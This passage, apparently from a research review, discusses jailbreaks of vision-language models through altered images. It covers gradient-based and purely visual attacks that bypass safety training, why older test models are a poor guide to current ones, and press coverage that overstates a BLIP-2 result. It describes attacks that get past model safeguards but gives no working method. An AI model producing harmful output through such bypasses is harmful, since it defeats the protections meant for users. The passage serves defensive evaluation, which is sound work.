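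Purely visual attacks that don't use gradients are also a current problem for closed models. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks could bypass safety training in tests that included GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Old test models and current ones

Most of the evidence for steering defences comes from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, both from 2023, and Qwen2-VL, from 2024. CARE's tests include Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025. By late 2026, people were using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Zhao and colleagues were testing the open models Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B.

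Older models are still useful for comparing defences, because many papers have used them and anyone can compute their gradients, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. Newer models may refuse more reliably. They may also read text in pictures better, which could make some visual attacks more effective. A closed service may add filters that an open model doesn't have.

Better refusals on ordinary inputs don't guarantee better resistance to gradient-based attacks. When given ordinary photographs, Qwen2-VL refused more reliably than MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, yet it had the highest jailbreak rate of the three under attack. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their attack succeeded within 500 steps whether or not the language model had been safety-trained. They note that adding vision can accidentally undo some of that training, so a developer who repeats the safety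 training on the finished model might get a better result.

Only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer gives access to, can run a full white-box test on it. Outsiders can test the public service, but they usually can't separate the model's behaviour from the effect of its filters. Developers can report white-box results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and known risks at release. To be comparable with the studies here, those results would have to come from images optimised against the released model, with separate rates for the model alone and for the complete service. A general refusal rate for harmful pictures would not measure the same thing.

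Press coverage can make a result on an old model sound much broader than it is. Zimmerman (2026) tells readers of a Florida International University article, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, that an altered picture of a panda can act "like a skeleton key" on their business's AI agent. The test behind this warning used JaiLIP images on BLIP-2, an open model from 2023.

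The article says that the altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 5% to nearly 10% or from 45% to nearly 90%. It also doesn't explain whether the attacker needs the model's weights or whether the images work on other models. Zimmerman limits some claims to "open-source or lightly protected systems", but the opening has no such limit.

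A business that runs BLIP-2 and accepts pictures from strangers has good reason to take the result seriously. Before drawing the same conclusion about a closed service, a business would need a test of that service or evidence that attack images made on BLIP-2 also work there.
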